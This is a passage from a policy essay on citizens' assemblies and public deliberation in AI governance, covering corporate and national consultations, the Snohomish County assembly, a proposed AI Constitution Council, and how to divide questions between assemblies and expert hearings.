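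| Swiss assembly, 2025 | 40 | EPFL, though members chose the issues | AI in society | No authority had to respond |
| Snohomish County assembly, 2026 | 29 | The organisers, with the county council's support | The county's own use of AI | The council recognised the work and is to say what it will adopt |

Anthropic's experiment had the most direct technical result. Participants went online to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals, but they did not meet or deliberate. Anthropic then trained one model on the public's rules and compared it with a model trained on its own rules. *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024) reports that the model trained on the public's rules showed less bias across nine social dimensions and did equally well on tests of language and mathematics. These tests did not cover catastrophic risk. In 2024 Anthropic added a principle on disability rights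 from the experiment to Claude's constitution. But the political theorist Hélène Landemore complains in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* that a small internal team, with some outside experts, wrote the new constitution of January 2026 without a public process.

OpenAI paid ten teams in 2023 to design ways of collecting public input. Landemore, who advised the programme, thinks the programme achieved far less than the company's reach would have allowed. After surveying about 1,000 people in 2025, OpenAI revised parts of its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave.

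Meta's forums came closer to an assembly, because people discussed the questions in small online groups before giving their opinions. The first, in 2022, gathered nearly 6,500 people from 32 countries to discuss bullying in virtual reality. In the 2023 forum on AI, majorities accepted human-like chatbots as long as users knew they were talking to a machine. Meta held another forum on AI in 2024. Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab worked with Meta on the forums, yet its associate director objected in September 2025 that small groups inside AI companies write the rules in private (Siu (2025), in *Let the Public Govern AI*).

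Britain's panel followed the public events around the November 2023 summit and called for a global AI body that would include citizens. Belgium's panel met over three weekends in early 2024, during the country's presidency of the EU Council. Its members could comment on the EU's future policy, but negotiators had already agreed on the AI Act in December 2023.

Snohomish County's assembly had the strongest link to a decision. Its organisers mailed 15,000 invitations, paid each member $500 and provided childcare. KNKX's *Snohomish County looks to its residents for AI policy* (2026) reports that the members passed 35 recommendations, each with at least 80% support. These included that humans make all final decisions and that county staff disclose when they use AI to answer residents' emails. A proposal that the county should not use AI to replace whole departments got 79%, one vote short of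 the threshold if all 29 members voted.

The members presented their report on 8 July 2026, and the council recognised their work that month, as Richmond (2026) reported in *Snohomish County Council recognizes civic assembly's work on AI*. This recognition doesn't commit the county to anything, so the council's explanation of which proposals it will and will not carry out is more important. HeraldNet's *Help the county write rules for AI's robots* expected that explanation to come after public hearings.

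These six groups considered how AI should behave or how governments should use and regulate it. None examined a particular developer's safety plan, so their work provides little evidence of how well an assembly would judge a frontier AI safety framework.

### The proposed Constitution Council

*Earning a Social License for Transformative AI* (Frazier, 2026) proposes giving citizens chosen by lot more power than any of these groups had. A People's AI Constitution Council would select constitutions for AI models, the documents that set out the values and instructions a developer trains a model to follow. A developer would have to adopt one of the selected constitutions to win federal contracts.

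The Council would have 100 members, who would train for three months and then serve two-year terms. It would choose three constitutions, which would normally stay in force for two years. AI companies, research organisations and members of the public who collected 100,000 signatures could submit candidate constitutions. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests models, would check the candidates for gaps and risks and test how models trained on them behaved. If models became much more capable before the two years ended, CAISI could reconvene the Council and suggest amendments.

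| | Advisory panel | Constitution Council |
|---|---|---|
| Members' task | Write recommendations | Choose three constitutions from a pool |
| Time | Usually a few days or weekends | Three months of training and a two-year term |
| Cost to a company of ignoring the result | Criticism | Loss of federal contracts |
| Who could overrule the members | Whoever commissioned the panel | Whoever could change the purchasing rule |

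Companies could still train models on other constitutions and give up the contracts. Frazier expects few to do so, and thinks private buyers would also come to prefer the approved constitutions. His plan has a practical advantage over a direct mandate because the government would be setting terms for its own purchases instead of telling every developer what values to build in.

The government would still keep much of the control. CAISI, which answers to the administration, would play a central part in preparing the training material. Lawfare warns that governments may use constitutions to confine models to particular values. A lottery makes that harder, but officials could still influence the members by choosing what to teach them and which candidates to criticise.

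A purchasing rule would also have to cover the models the government buys. Anthropic acknowledges that some of its specialised models do not fully fit Claude's constitution, and *Corporations Constituting Intelligence* argues that this exempts models Anthropic supplies to the Defense Department. Even a rule that covered every model would not change developers' safety plans. A constitution could require a model to refuse to help build a biological weapon, while the developer's framework still lacked a test of whether the model does so. The Council could address this by also selecting minimum testing standards, though Frazier does not propose it.

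Enforcement would raise the problem of standing again. A company that lost a contract could formally protest that the winner's model did not comply, but a Council member probably could not, because US rules reserve such protests for bidders.

### Objections to assemblies

People can ask important questions about AI without a degree in machine learning, though many doubt that a randomly selected group could understand frontier AI. The French members had lawyers and technical advisers to turn their ideas into detailed proposals, and Giraudet and colleagues found that this help did not take away their freedom to choose. In Snohomish, a software executive who briefed the members was struck by their questions about what happens to their data when a supplier is sold, and who is responsible when an algorithm influences a decision about a permit.

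*What an AI Citizens’ Assembly Should—and Should Not—Decide*, a 2026 essay, argues that diagnosing a technical failure needs speed, specialised knowledge and sometimes information too dangerous to share with a large group. It suggests that assemblies instead set the limits of emergency powers beforehand and judge afterwards whether officials kept to them. An assembly could not have decided in a day whether to shut down Anthropic's models in June 2026, but it could have agreed in advance what kind of danger would justify cutting off a hospital that relied on them.

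Whoever pays for an assembly can also influence its recommendations. In Switzerland, an AI research centre organised the assembly and one of its professors gave the opening briefing. The members recommended lasting public funding for AI research, naming EPFL as an example. On average they left with a more favourable view of AI, though this may simply be because they had learned more about it. They rated the centre's neutrality at 9.8 out of 11, and an earlier survey had found that people in the region trusted universities more than any other organisation it asked about. Still, a sponsor with no stake in the outcome would have avoided doubts about whether the organiser had influenced it.

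Sponsors have even more influence over which questions members can discuss. When Snohomish members raised the environmental cost of data centres, facilitators steered them back to the county's own use of AI. A few members wrote environmental proposals in their own time, and the organisers eventually attached them as an appendix. The French members had more freedom over their agenda, and they removed a carbon tax from it. A developer could sponsor an assembly on how polite its chatbot should be and leave out whether to release its next model. To prevent this, assemblies on AI safety could have an independent committee set the question and give members the right to add to it by vote.

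Weak follow-through is the best-documented failing of citizens' assemblies. The French think tank Terra Nova suggests legal rules that would bind whoever convenes an assembly, including on the commitment they make to its members (Terra Nova's *Citizen’s Climate Convention*). A law could, for example, require the authority to answer each recommendation by a deadline and report later on what it had done. Politicians could still choose which recommendations to adopt, but they would have to defend their choices, and the later report could prevent years of dispute over how many recommendations had been carried out.

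National assemblies also leave out most of the people a global catastrophe would kill. A global assembly of 100 people chosen at random would include about four Americans and 18 Indians. Such a group met online in 2021 to discuss climate change, so the method is feasible, but no government had to act on its declaration. Connected by Data's *OpenGovHub discussion* (2024) listed looser arrangements, including local dialogues in many places that follow a common framework and feed into one global report. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign is now trying to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance.

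To move faster, Landemore would first ask the biggest AI companies to consult the public through their own chatbots. Online deliberation would follow, then national assemblies and finally a global one. She concedes that chatbot users do not represent humanity and that the models summarising their answers have their own biases. Her plan would also put the companies in charge of the first draft of the principles meant to govern them. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore 2026), she and Audrey Tang instead call for an assembly independent of developers and governments. They think rivals would slow down if they could trust each other to do the same, and that a body credible to all of them could help. The assembly's members would still depend on technical evaluators to find out whether a company had kept its word.

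Finally, an advisory assembly cannot enforce its recommendations, and its members could not sue a developer merely for ignoring them. Giving members binding power would create a different problem, because voters did not choose them and cannot remove them. The philosopher Cristina Lafont calls assemblies "shortcuts" that bypass the wider public when governments rely on them too much. There is some evidence for her view in France, where the members declined to put their proposals to a referendum and their work failed to win significant support among the broader public. Ireland avoided the problem by holding referendums after its assemblies, and voters agreed with the assembly in two of three. For a technical standard, a vote in the legislature would be more practical than a referendum.

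### Dividing the work between an assembly and a hearing

In the Snohomish assembly, a group of members proposed that the county stop using any AI system if an audit found an error rate above 15%, while others wanted a limit closer to 5%. Experts can't say which limit is right, because that depends on how much harm people will accept in return for a faster or cheaper service. But once the county has chosen a limit, whether a particular system exceeds it is a factual question, and an assembly of 29 residents should not decide it by vote.

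American nuclear hearings already separate these questions, because boards refuse to hear challenges to the regulations. In the 1970s, a nuclear plant's neighbours could not get a hearing for their objections to the legal limit on radiation exposure. An assembly could have given them, and the people who benefited from the plant's electricity, a place to argue about the limit.

| Question about a frontier model | Better forum |
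|---|---|
| How much extra risk is acceptable in return for an earlier release? | Assembly |
| Should developers give priority to preventing biological attacks or large-scale fraud? | Assembly |
| Did the developer test the disputed laboratory technique? | Hearing |
| Do the results support its claim that the model is safe? | Hearing |
| When the evidence is unclear, must the developer prove safety or the critic prove danger? | Assembly, for the general rule; hearing, for its application |

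The last question is the hardest to assign, and it may be the most important one for AI because experts disagree so widely about the risks. Specialists can assess how strong the evidence is, but they cannot decide on technical grounds alone who should bear the consequences if it turns out to be wrong.

Suppose an assembly recommended that no developer release a model that substantially improved an untrained person's success at a dangerous laboratory procedure. The legislature would have to turn this recommendation into law and define "substantially" in a way that evaluators could measure. The biologist who noticed the missing test could then cite that law at a hearing, where the developer would have to show with evidence that its framework met the standard.
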